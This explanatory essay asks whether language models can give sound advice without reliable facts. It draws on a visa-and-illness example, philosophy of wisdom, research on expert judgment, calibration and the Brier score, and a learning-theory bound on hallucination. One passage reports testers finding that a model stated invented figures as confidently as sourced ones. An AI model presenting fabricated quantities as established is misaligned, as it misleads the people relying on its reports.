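# Can language models judge well without reliable factual knowledge?

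## What the question asks

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people ask these chatbots for advice about illness, money, law and work. The replies often read like advice from a sensible friend, but they also contain factual errors, and often nothing in the wording shows where. Asking whether such a system can judge well tests the old assumption that good judgment depends on knowing the relevant facts. Judgment here means assessing what is true, what matters or what to do in a particular case where no rule settles the answer.

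Suppose an American engineer with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, is offered a job in Toronto and asks a chatbot whether to take it. The chatbot might advise her to find out how her treatment will continue before she resigns, talk to her specialist, weigh the career against the distance from her family, and keep open the option of returning. This general advice would suit most people with most chronic illnesses in most countries, and medical authorities offer much the same. Coronado and Hynes (2026), in *Travelers with Chronic Illnesses*, a chapter of the US Centers for Disease Control's handbook on travel medicine, write that a chronic condition is usually no reason to stay at home, and they advise patients to see a clinician four to six weeks before departure and before paying for anything non-refundable.

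Whether she should take this job also depends on specific facts. Canada can refuse entry on health grounds, and according to the Government of Canada's *Medical inadmissibility* page, the rule covers anyone who applies to visit, study, work or settle. One ground is "excessive demand" on health or social services, which officials assess largely by comparing the expected cost of the applicant's publicly funded care with three times the Canadian average per person. *Excessive demand on health services and on social services*, the immigration department's (IRCC's) published instructions for its staff, puts the limit at C$8,019 a year for assessments before 16 March 2022, C$24,057 for the rest of that year and C$27,162 from January 2025. IRCC's *Program delivery update* (2026) records another change on 2 January 2026.

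If the engineer's care would cost Canadian governments C$20,000 a year, she would be far over the 2021 limit but comfortably under the 2025 one. A chatbot that gave the old figure in the same careful and kindly tone could steer her away from a job she could have had. Even under the old limit, a temporary policy between June 2018 and March 2022 exempted applicants whose costs stayed below C$24,057 and who met certain other conditions. Medicines count towards the total only where governments pay more than half of the cost.

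Her insurance raises the same difficulty. Coronado and Hynes warn that most domestic American policies do not cover illness acquired and treated abroad. According to Unbound Medicine's *Obtaining Health Care Abroad*, the policies travelers buy to fill the gap often exclude costs related to preexisting conditions. Some countries also bar visitors from bringing in certain medicines, especially narcotics and psychotropic drugs, which would matter if she takes something for pain or anxiety.

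Facts like these are decision-relevant, meaning that the recommendation would change if they were different. Many errors don't involve such facts. A chatbot that gave the 2025 limit as C$24,057 would be wrong, but its advice to the engineer would still be right, because C$20,000 is below both that figure and the actual limit. The same mistake would mislead a colleague whose care costs C$25,000.

### Judgment as an upper storey

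People commonly think of judgment as resting on knowledge, which includes names, quantities, causes, rules in force and details of the case. The popular version of this idea is information science's data-information-knowledge-wisdom pyramid, with data at the base and wisdom at the top. Eduardo (2026), in *From Data to Wisdom*, finds a literary precursor in T. S. Eliot, who asked in 1934, "Where is the wisdom we have lost in knowledge?" Russell Ackoff gave the influential account of the hierarchy in 1989. He described it in prose and gave it five levels, with understanding between knowledge and wisdom. Later writers drew it as a pyramid and usually left understanding out.

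The pyramid is a weak argument. Eduardo cites Jennifer Rowley, who documented in 2007 how inconsistently authors define the levels, and Martin Frické, who in 2009 disputed that knowledge rises in a straight line from uninterpreted data. The step from knowledge to wisdom is the weakest. KMWorld's *The great chain of knowledge*, a trade-magazine column, grants that knowledge contains information and information contains data, but objects that wisdom need not contain anything in particular, so a person could conceivably be wise without knowing much data. (Theories of wisdom differ on how much factual knowledge it takes.) Facts are also not enough for good judgment. Eduardo separates predicting a risk, appraising how reliable the prediction is and judging what to do about it, and notes that even a well-supported prediction does not determine the right action, so the engineer could have every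 number right and still choose badly.

The picture also conflates a claim about where good judgment comes from with a claim about what supports it. The first is that people become judicious by gathering facts and working upwards. Language models challenge this claim, because their training text already contains an enormous number of finished human judgments, which a model can imitate without retracing the steps that led to them. The second is that this advice to this engineer is good only if certain things are true about visas and insurance. Imitation doesn't weaken that claim, because an imitated judgment about a visa still fails if the visa limit has changed.

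### Two senses of grounding

Support of this kind is evidential grounding, which means that a judgment depends on facts or evidence that support it. Writers on AI more often use "grounding" to mean sensory grounding, the link between words and perceived things. The classic puzzle about sensory grounding comes from Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined a system that tries to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The system would go from one string of meaningless symbols to the next without connecting any of them to things in the world.

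Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, identify five senses of "grounding" in the literature. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking. Epistemic grounding ties language to stored information, as in MYCIN, a 1970s program that searched medical facts and rules to suggest diagnoses of blood infections. The other three senses concern reference to things in the world, relations among words, and common ground between speakers.

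Philosophers still disagree about how far models escape Harnad's puzzle. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models get round it without solving it, because human authors have already connected words to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's internal states can refer to things in the world, and that a body and a camera are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that any such reference would come from traces of human usage in language.

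The engineer's problem can be addressed without settling that dispute. An official who has never been ill can know the exact dollar limit for the visa when someone who has lived with Crohn's disease for thirty years gets it wrong. The engineer needs advice that has evidential grounding. This is somewhat wider than the epistemic sense of grounding in Coelho Mollo and Millière's list, because the evidence includes what she types in about her own case as well as anything in a database.

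### Three questions

"Can a model judge well without reliable facts?" covers three questions, and evidence on one of them may settle nothing about the others.

Researchers can test whether advice can sound good without reliable facts by asking readers. They show people advice from models and from professionals, hide who wrote it, and ask them to rate how helpful or sensible it is. The ratings reflect accuracy only as far as the raters can check it. The engineer, reading on her own, would have no reason to rate a reply with the figure C$8,019 below one with C$27,162.

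To test whether advice can be right without reliable factual knowledge, researchers need to compare it with what happened afterwards or with what competent experts would recommend from the same file. Readers' ratings can't settle the question because they record only impressions. Researchers also need to measure separately what the model knows, because a correct recommendation from a model that had the facts doesn't show that a model can do without them. A more direct test is to change a fact that matters to the decision and see whether the recommendation changes with it. This care is needed because advice can be right for reasons unrelated to what the adviser knows. If nine in ten applicants succeed, "go ahead and apply" is right nine times in ten, even if the adviser knows nothing about cost limits.

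Part of the question is whether anyone can have reason to trust a model's judgment. An adviser can be right quite often and still leave the listener unable to tell when. A reason for trust could come from a track record on similar cases, from confidence that rises and falls with accuracy, or from sources the listener can look up. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a report on the two models' abilities and risks, describes a weakness of this kind. Chemistry testers found that the model gave derived quantities with the same confidence whether it had sourced, interpolated or invented them, and that they could tell which only by working the quantity out again. The expert chemists still rated the model's help at or near specialist level overall, so general incompetence does not explain the flaw. Studies of users measure something different, which is whether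 people actually rely on advice more when it deserves trust.

### How a model comes by its facts

The way developers build a language model gives grounds for doubting its facts. In pretraining, the long first stage, they split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and computes a probability for every possible next token. A training procedure compares this prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token a little more probable in that context. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such process from end to end. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the base stages of the larger model took about 47 of the run's 56 days.

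Developers filter this text for quality and remove duplicates, but the training procedure itself doesn't check whether the text is true. Training on a page from 2021 that gives the visa limit as C$8,019 makes the model more likely to repeat that number, just as training on a page from 2025 makes it more likely to repeat C$27,162.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a common recipe. Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-token training on pairs of prompts and suitable responses, which teaches the model the form of a helpful answer. Preference optimization trains the model on pairs of responses in which the better one is marked. (An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses such comparisons to train a separate reward model, whose scores then guide the language model's training.) Reinforcement learning with verifiable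 rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as checking a final answer in mathematics against the known solution. Some of the preferences come from paid workers. Anthropic, for example, engages such workers through data-work platforms.

These signals reflect factual accuracy only in some cases. A rater who does not know the Canadian limit will tend to prefer the clearer or kinder reply. A diligent rater may look the limit up, but the rating still applies to the whole response and does not record the correct limit. Automatic rules work only where someone can write one.

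A language model's parameters don't store facts in a table with a value, a date and a source in each row. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes facts and linguistic patterns as spread together over billions of opaque parameters, which makes a single fact hard to inspect, verify or update. Its method moves part of the factual knowledge into an external database and trains the model to look things up there. *Facts in Stats* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to the pretraining data and tracked their probabilities. The knowledge built up through many small updates and gradually decayed unless the fact appeared again. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that models are more likely to recall facts that appear more often in the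 training text. Unlike a database row, which can be read from either end, a stored fact may also be retrievable in only one direction. According to research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026), fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A".

The visa limit presents all these difficulties. It is an obscure number that changes every January, and its old values still circulate. A model that has only weakly learned the limit may still produce a figure. If that figure is plausible and confidently stated but false, researchers call it a hallucination, whatever the cause.

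Many chatbots can now search the web or work from a document that the user supplies, so the current figure may be in the model's input. The advice still depends on a fact, though one that is retrieved rather than stored, and on the search finding the page for the right year.

We also can't infer how many facts a model knows from how well it reasons. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 96.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while its predecessor of the same size, OLMo 2 Instruct, scores 49.2. On PopQA, a quiz about particular people, places and works, the newer model scores lower, with 30.9 against 37.2. Competition mathematics is very different from advice about a job, and the two models differ in many respects, so this is only weak evidence that a model can reason better while knowing fewer facts.

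### Calibration and discrimination

A model with patchy knowledge could still deserve some trust if it were less confident where it knew less. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of ten claims made with 70% confidence, seven should be true. Researchers test calibration on hundreds or thousands of claims, because even a perfectly calibrated source would get exactly seven out of ten right only about 27% of the time.

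Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 70% of applicants get their visas, a forecaster who tells every applicant "70%" is calibrated, but she is only repeating the base rate, the overall share of successes, so no applicant learns anything about their own case. She lacks discrimination. For a model, discrimination is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, reflects both properties. For each of N claims, take the stated probability f, subtract the outcome o (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) and square the difference. The score is the average:

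Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. A claim made at 70% adds 0.09 to the sum if it is true and 0.49 if it is false. Take twenty claims of which fourteen are true, and four sources that state their confidence differently:

| Stated confidence | Calibrated | Discriminates | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for all twenty | yes | no | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten claims (nine true), 50% for the other ten (five true) | yes | partly | 0.17 |
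| 90% for all twenty | no | no | 0.25 |
| 99% for the fourteen true claims, 95% for the six false ones | no | perfectly | 0.27 |

The score is exactly a starting value set by the base rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, plus a term for miscalibration and minus a term for discrimination. For the source that attaches 90% to everything, overconfidence adds 0.04, which gives 0.25, the same score as answering "50%" every time. The source in the bottom row has the worst score of the four, but anyone with its past record could use it very well by believing its answers when it states 99% confidence and disbelieving them when it states 95%. The engineer has only one reply and no record, and would take 95% to mean near certainty.

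## Whether good judgment requires knowledge: arguments from philosophy and human expertise

Philosophers call good judgment about how to live practical wisdom, and they disagree about how much a wise person has to know. Most of them picture the wise person as someone worth asking for advice, so their arguments are relevant to the engineer with Crohn's disease and her chatbot. Psychologists have studied the same question by comparing experts' judgments with what happened afterwards.

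### Practical wisdom and particulars

Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom (*phronesis*), a grasp of how to act and live, from theoretical wisdom (*sophia*), a deep grasp of how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) quotes his examples of Anaxagoras and Thales, who knew remarkable and difficult things but lacked practical wisdom because they did not know what was good for themselves. Aristotle still thought practical wisdom requires knowledge of contingent facts (facts that could have been otherwise) where these are useful for living well.

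Good judgment requires knowledge of particulars because people act in particular circumstances. According to Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, Aristotle thought that becoming virtuous requires reflecting on particulars as well as universals, since whether telling the truth is honest depends on when, how and why someone tells it. Swartwood imagines a person who reliably produces general sayings that inspire others but who makes bad decisions in his own life. This person has at most "advice-guru-wisdom", and we have no more reason to call him practically wise than to call a chess player who never wins an expert. A chatbot that tells the engineer to plan ahead and talk to her specialist might be similar. It has no life of its own to make decisions about, so its failures would show only in the lives of the people it advises.

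Many philosophers also think that nobody could write the wise person's understanding down as rules, because the factors are too many and too complex, and because a clever teenager who memorized the rules would still lack the experience to apply them. Swartwood reports Julia Annas's version of this point, that we can't expect a computer manual that takes a description of any situation and points to the answer. The argument is about principles that an unwise person could understand and apply. A language model's parameters are not principles of that kind, so the argument doesn't prove that no program could judge well. The point about particulars does apply to language models, because any judge needs the details of the case.

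Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, makes the strongest demand for knowledge. Being wise, Grimm argues, consists in knowing how to live well, and this takes three further kinds of knowledge:

- knowledge of what is good or important for well-being
- knowledge of where one stands relative to those goods
- knowledge of a strategy for obtaining them

Grimm supports each condition by describing someone who fails it. People do not seek advice about life from someone whose priorities look wrong. Smith, an invented husband, is right that a loving marriage matters to his well-being, but he believes he has one when his selfishness has been eroding it for years. He makes no effort to improve it and looks like a fool. Someone who knew what mattered and that she was far from having it, but had no idea how to get closer, would not seem wise either.

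These conditions concern a person's knowledge of her own life, but they also apply to advisers. Grimm points out that someone who can't tell how far a community is from flourishing can't give it effective advice. In the engineer's case, the first condition covers the relative importance of health, career and family, which a model could plausibly learn from the human judgments in its training text. Where she stands depends on the cost of her care, the limit in force and the terms of her insurance. A chatbot that had sensible priorities but relied on the 2021 limit would be in Smith's position.

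Grimm also offers a way to weaken the demand for knowledge. Wisdom is needed where certainty or ready information is lacking, and a matter requires less discernment the more a formula can decide it. Reading the visa limit off an official page takes no wisdom. A wise adviser could leave that to someone else, as long as she knew that the limit mattered and that she didn't know it.

### Wise people with false beliefs

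Sharon Ryan objects to making knowledge a requirement for wisdom. Nobody can know something false, and much of what educated people once counted as knowledge has turned out to be false. A theory that required knowledge would therefore exclude Socrates, Confucius, Hypatia and almost everyone else who died long ago. In the passage that Grimm quotes, Ryan's main example is the astronomer Ptolemy, who discussed his ideas with the best scientists of his time and was wrong about most of the solar system. Ryan regards this as bad luck that should not count against him. Ryan instead requires a wise person to have justified beliefs about a wide range of subjects, including science, history and how to live.

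Ryan adds that a person unknowingly trapped in a simulation, as in the film *The Matrix*, could still be wise. Grimm replies by imagining Confucius in such a simulation. Confucius would still know that friendship and fairness are important, but he would believe he had friends when he had only strings of computer code. Grimm considers him less than wise because he would be wrong about where he stood in relation to almost everything he valued. Grimm judges Ptolemy more favorably, because we can suppose that Ptolemy's mistakes about the planets did not affect his beliefs about his own friendships and virtues. Grimm admits that neither verdict is entirely clear.

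How much false beliefs impair judgment depends on whether they bear on the question being asked. An ancient sage's errors about astronomy had little bearing on the questions people brought to him. If someone had asked him how to treat an infected wound, however, his well-supported but false beliefs about the body could have killed the patient. Ryan would still call him wise, and she may be right, but her argument about who deserves to be called wise does not show that such a person's advice would be correct.

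Other philosophers disagree about which subjects a wise person has to master. Dennis Whitcomb imagines two people who know equally well how to live, one of whom knows more about a valuable academic subject, and expects us to judge that person wiser. Shane Ryan denies that knowing a little more chemistry makes anyone wiser. He argues that wisdom is about living well, which explains why we expect good advice from wise people and allows for wise people who never had a modern education. On his account, wisdom requires understanding. One reason to require it is that someone who had only taken other people's word about how to live could not give the kind of advice a wise person gives. This could be a problem for language models, since they learn from what people wrote, unless they can learn something more flexible from it than the statements themselves.

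The view most favorable to a model with poor factual knowledge is that wisdom is general and does not concern particulars. This view is one response to an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which two people understand life equally well, but only one knows how to open an emergency airway by piercing the neck. That knowledge can be vital to someone's well-being, yet it seems odd to say that it makes its owner wiser. Aristotle can be cited in support, because he described the practically wise man as deliberating well about the good life in general, as opposed to health or strength. On this view, a model that knew what matters in life could count as wise even if it got the visa limit wrong.

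The entry notes that this response limits the advice a wise person could give. When someone is choking, the person to ask is the one who knows where to cut. If wisdom excludes such knowledge, wisdom alone is not enough to make advice right.

Even the weaker views do not allow a wise person to believe whatever sounds plausible. Sharon Ryan requires that the wise person have very few unjustified beliefs. Shane Ryan requires that she believe as she ought to in all but a few cases, which sometimes means suspending belief. Grimm compares Sharon Ryan's position with David Hume's remark that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. A model that states a half-learned visa limit as firmly as the capital of France fails to do this, and if it fails often, dropping the truth requirement will not make it wise. It would need something like calibration, along with abstention (declining to answer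 or saying that it does not know).

Sharon Ryan asks that confidence match the evidence, while tests of calibration compare it with the truth, which is in this respect a stricter standard. Ptolemy could have held every belief exactly as firmly as his evidence warranted and still been badly calibrated about the planets, because the evidence was misleading. Humility alone would not be enough either. The encyclopedia considers a theory, drawn from Plato's account of Socrates, that people are wiser the less they think they have answered the great philosophical questions. It rejects the theory partly because any honest beginner in philosophy would count as wise. An adviser who answered "I don't know" to every question would never be overconfident, but would not help the engineer.

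### When to trust an expert's intuition

Several philosophers model wisdom on skill, and Swartwood has compared wisdom to the expert decisions of firefighters, which draw on both intuition and deliberation. Psychologists long disagreed about how far to trust such expertise. Those who studied heuristics and biases collected cases in which confident professionals were wrong, while those who studied naturalistic decision making, or how experienced people decide on the job, collected cases of remarkable skill. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) compared the two traditions and found that they mostly agreed.

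Kahneman and Klein conclude that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Nobody can learn cues that don't exist, and learning the ones that do takes practice and prompt feedback. They add that feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being accurate, so an expert's confidence is a poor substitute for checking whether the two conditions hold.

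They wrote about people, so applying their conditions to models is an analogy. In competition mathematics the analogy favors the model, because the subject is perfectly regular and training with verifiable rewards gives feedback on every answer. The analogy is less favorable for advice about jobs and illness, because raters judge how good a reply looks soon after it appears, and training includes no feedback on whether the engineer got her visa or was glad that she moved. Matt Stichter has discussed a similar worry about human wisdom, that skills need feedback and it is hard to find out whether one got a moral decision right. A model does start with an advantage, because its training text records lessons that people learned from long experience, though it also records the wrong lessons they drew.

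Wrong facts undermine judgment even when both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold. Skilled intuition works by recognizing a familiar pattern in the case at hand, so it depends on having the right facts about that case. A physician with superb intuition who picks up the wrong patient's chart will reach a sound judgment about the wrong patient. Meeting the conditions gives us reason to trust an adviser's pattern recognition, but it doesn't ensure that the adviser has the details right.

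### Crude rules that beat experts

Some of the best evidence that judgment can succeed with little knowledge comes from very simple formulas. A linear model makes a prediction by multiplying each of several cues by a weight and adding up the results:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

In a proper linear model, a statistical procedure chooses the weights that best predict the outcome. In an improper model, the weights are chosen some other way, most simply by making them all equal. Research that followed Paul Meehl's book on clinical and statistical prediction had found that proper models outperform clinical intuition at predicting a number, such as a graduate student's grade average, from other numbers. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, presented evidence that improper models also outperform clinical intuition, and that equal weights do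 quite well.

Harford's *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026) retells one of Dawes's examples. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and later small studies reached the same conclusion. Subtracting the number of arguments from the number of times a couple had sex gives a linear model with weights of +1 and −1. Dawes's point was that such a crude rule could predict something as important as a couple's happiness, though he did not think the result profound.

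In *Model complexity*, Collins attributes the success of equal weights to the bias-variance trade-off. Weights fitted to a limited sample partly reflect accidents of that sample, and would come out differently in another. Equal weights are usually a little wrong, but they don't vary from sample to sample. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reports that even linear models with randomly chosen weights did better than human judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. They also beat "bootstrapped" judges, which are linear models fitted to a judge's own past decisions.

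A small calculation shows which errors such a rule tolerates. Suppose four cues are unrelated to each other and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. If the cues are on a common scale, the prediction's correlation with the outcome is 0.3 × Σw / √(Σw²). With equal weights this comes to 0.60, which is the best that any weights can do here. Various mistakes bring it down:

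| What the adviser gets wrong | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| Gives two of the cues double weight | 0.57 |
| Leaves one cue out | 0.52 |
| Misreads every cue, with as much random error as real variation | 0.42 |
| Counts one cue in the wrong direction | 0.30 |

Misjudging how much each cue matters barely lowers the correlation, but getting the direction of a single cue backwards halves it. Random errors in the facts have an effect between these two, because errors in different cues partly cancel. They would not cancel if they were all in the same direction, as they might be if everything the adviser had read about Toronto's prices dated from 2021.

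An adviser with noisy facts could therefore do well on questions that depend on many facts, because its errors may partly cancel out. A chatbot that was somewhat wrong about Toronto's rents, salaries and winters could still be right that the engineer would like it there. But if it got one number wrong about her visa, that error alone could make its answer wrong.

Dawes's results make it plausible that an adviser can be right without knowing exactly how much each thing matters. They give less reason to think an adviser can do without knowing the case, because someone still has to choose the cues, know which way they point, and count the couple's arguments. In Grimm's terms, an adviser can know only roughly what is important but has to know fairly accurately where the person stands. The results also concern numerical predictions from numerical cues, and few people who ask for advice present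 their problem that way, though Dawes did discuss using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police.

### Plausibility in place of evaluation

Some researchers deny that language models judge at all. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which the text so far sets the probability of each next step. Nothing in the walk, they argue, separates true continuations from false ones, only likely ones from unlikely ones. They divide human judgment into seven stages and find what they call a fault line between people and models at each:

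| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | start from perception and social experience | start from text |
| Parsing | take in a situation | cut text into tokens |
| Experience | use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive physics and psychology | use statistical associations |
| Motivation | have emotions, goals and values | have no aims of their own |
| Causality | reason with causal models and counterfactuals | depend on surface correlations |
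| Metacognition | monitor their uncertainty and can suspend judgment | cannot, and must always produce an output |
| Value | express identity and morality, with something at stake | predict the next token |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the result "epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users feel they know something without having judged it. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026), which also reports the group's experiment on the credibility of news sources, Quattrociocchi compares a model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. The paper calls epistemia a feature of the architecture, whereas the magazine article calls it a flaw in how people interpret models.

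The thesis explains how advice can sound good without reliable facts, but it does little to show whether the advice can be right, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate. Dawes's rules also count against treating the fault lines as limits on accuracy. A sum of equally weighted cues has no perception, memory, goals or knowledge of causes, and can't detect its own mistakes, yet it predicts better than clinicians on the tasks Dawes described. One could object that only the person who chose the cues is judging. That may be the right way to use the word, but the engineer would still want to know how often the formula's output is correct.

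Whitcomb thinks a deeply depressed person with no desire to live well could still be wise, and says he would take such a person's advice to heart. Other philosophers doubt that this person would be wise, but the advice would plausibly still be good. If so, an adviser can give good advice without motivation of its own.

Metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, matters for trust. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, when a model writes "I'm not sure", the phrase is a linguistic construction that doesn't reflect any internal signal of confidence. Experiments can test this claim. If it is correct, such phrases should not help us identify wrong answers once we account for the topic and difficulty of the question.

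Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater also argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind but less sure about the hard kind.

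*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on Springer Nature's research communities website, replies that calling ChatGPT's output bullshit is a category mistake. Only an agent can be indifferent to truth, it argues, and a model is no more indifferent than a mathematical function is to its output. This casts doubt on the label but gives no reason to trust the output more, since the post also denies that models have beliefs and warns about systems that imitate expertise.

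Indifference to truth does not make a statement false. A student who bluffs through an exam by copying from a good textbook will get many answers right. But if the bullshit thesis is right, we lose one ordinary reason for trust. When a pharmacist tells us how to take a medicine, we rely partly on the assumption that she is trying to get it right. If a model isn't trying to do anything, we need another reason to believe it, such as a record of accuracy. The thesis is less convincing where developers train a model against known correct answers, because that training selects for correctness whether or not the model cares about it. But no such check exists for most of what the engineer wants to know.

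### Whether models have beliefs

Both criticisms infer what goes on inside a model from what developers train it to do. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein consider this inference a mistake, because a system whose training does not aim at truth may still track the truth as a means to its goal. They point to evolution, which favored reproduction and still produced humans who track the truth in some domains some of the time. They had argued earlier, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

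Herrmann and Levinstein do not assert that models have beliefs. They propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state mostly matches the truth on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: a model that represents "Paris is in France" as true represents "Paris is not in France" as false, and rephrasing a sentence makes no difference.
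- Uniformity: the same representation of truth works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the state when it produces its output.

Their first criterion, accuracy, raised a version of the dispute between Grimm and Sharon Ryan. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, as Ryan might, and acknowledged the philosophical appeal of that standard. They preferred accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs explain a model's success better than reasonable ones do. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the criteria to large models and found strong accuracy and use but only moderate coherence. They concluded that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly identifies a belief by its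 role in a system.

Other arguments that models have beliefs rely less on measurements inside the models. The simplest, in *Are language models rational?* (2024), is that models can say what the capital of France is, so we naturally take them to know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper also warns that carrying information is not enough for belief, since not every representation is a belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) proposes that everyday practice gives us a provisional basis for attributing undemanding states such as knowledge and belief to models, but not consciousness. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* holds that facts about belief depend on actual and potential behavior and conscious experience, not on deep facts about cognitive architecture.

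If these philosophers are right, "it has no beliefs" is a poor reason to dismiss a model's advice, but their arguments don't give us a reason to accept that advice. A model could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria and still believe that the visa limit is C$8,019, because the accuracy criterion covers only questions that the model should be able to answer.

A model's beliefs matter more when we want to know why it recommends something. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates and gives respectable reasons for its recommendations while relying on race or gender. A method for reading the model's beliefs might reveal this bias, which its stated reasons would hide.

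### Trust in a dependable process

We may be able to trust a source without settling what it is. Reliabilists hold, roughly, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. We trust a thermometer on this basis, without assuming that it understands heat. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly say that trusting an AI system need not require looking inside it if other conditions are met, such as robust and reliable estimates of its uncertainty.

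Quattrociocchi and colleagues would reject this, since they count epistemia as a harm even when a model's output is accurate and calibrated. They think a user who accepts the answer has skipped the evaluation that makes a belief her own. This objection is serious if she wants to understand her situation, and it resembles the argument that a wise person needs more than other people's word. But if the engineer only wants to know whether she can work in Toronto, she may be content with an answer from a source that is nearly always right about such things.

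The words "about such things" create a difficulty for reliabilism. Any answer can be described as the product of many different processes, and their success rates can differ widely. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A model might be right on 95% of all factual questions, 80% of questions about Canadian immigration and 40% of questions about limits that change every January. All three figures would describe the process that produced the engineer's answer, but the 95% figure would badly mislead her. Grimm notes that reliabilist theories do not establish which processes are reliable, so others have to find out. For a language model, that means measuring accuracy separately for narrow kinds of questions, and again when either the model or the facts change.

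## Why models learn general patterns better than isolated facts

Learning theory predicts which kinds of questions a language model is likely to get wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts from arbitrary ones. Systematic facts follow from a pattern, so a model that has learned how numbers are ordered can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two together. Arbitrary facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them stated. The paper's example is that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model trained on a million other people's lunches would learn a lot about what people usually eat, but almost nothing about what she ate that day.

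Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on what else the model has learned. The Canadian limit of C$24,057 is exactly three times the C$8,019 it replaced, so a model that had learned the old figure and that the limit tripled could work out the new one. It could not work out the 2025 figure of C$27,162 in the same way, because that depends on what health care cost in the meantime.

Kalai and Vempala don't discuss advice, but their distinction suggests why a model might be good at general advice and bad at particulars. The advice to arrange treatment before resigning from a job recurs, in different words, in texts about diabetes, asthma and epilepsy from many countries, so a model can learn it even if it retains nothing else from most of them. A model can also learn from pages about other people's insurance policies which exclusions are common, but it can only guess whether the engineer's own policy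 excludes Crohn's disease.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Kalai and Vempala turn this idea into a lower bound on how often a pretrained model states falsehoods. Their argument starts with the facts missing from the training text. If n statements are drawn at random from everything people write, the missing mass is the probability that the next statement drawn gives a fact that none of the first n gave. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but Alan Turing devised an estimate of it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the share of the n statements whose fact occurs exactly once among them.

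The estimate works because of a symmetry. Shuffle n + 1 statements and look at the last one. It is new if its fact occurs nowhere else in the pile. Every statement is equally likely to come last, so the probability that the last one is new equals the expected share of one-off statements in the pile. Suppose a tiny corpus has ten statements about birthdays, four giving Einstein's, four giving Marie Curie's and two giving those of two private individuals. Two statements in ten are one-offs, so the next statement has roughly a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks. (The share counts statements and not people. Half of the four people appear only once.)

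If a fifth of the birthday statements in real text give birthdays that the model has never seen, a model that gave such statements no probability would predict badly. Pretraining therefore pushes the total probability of these statements towards a fifth.

Kalai and Vempala express this as a calibration condition. The pieces of information that a model generates with a given probability should have that same probability, on average, in natural text. The condition concerns how often the model produces a statement, not how much confidence it states. It is a weak requirement, because a program that generated every possible statement equally often would meet it while producing mostly nonsense.

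The model still has to spread that fifth over particular statements, and nothing in its training text shows which of the unseen ones are true. If false statements of that kind vastly outnumber true ones, nearly all the probability goes to falsehoods. The result, which holds with at least 99% probability for any learning algorithm, is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

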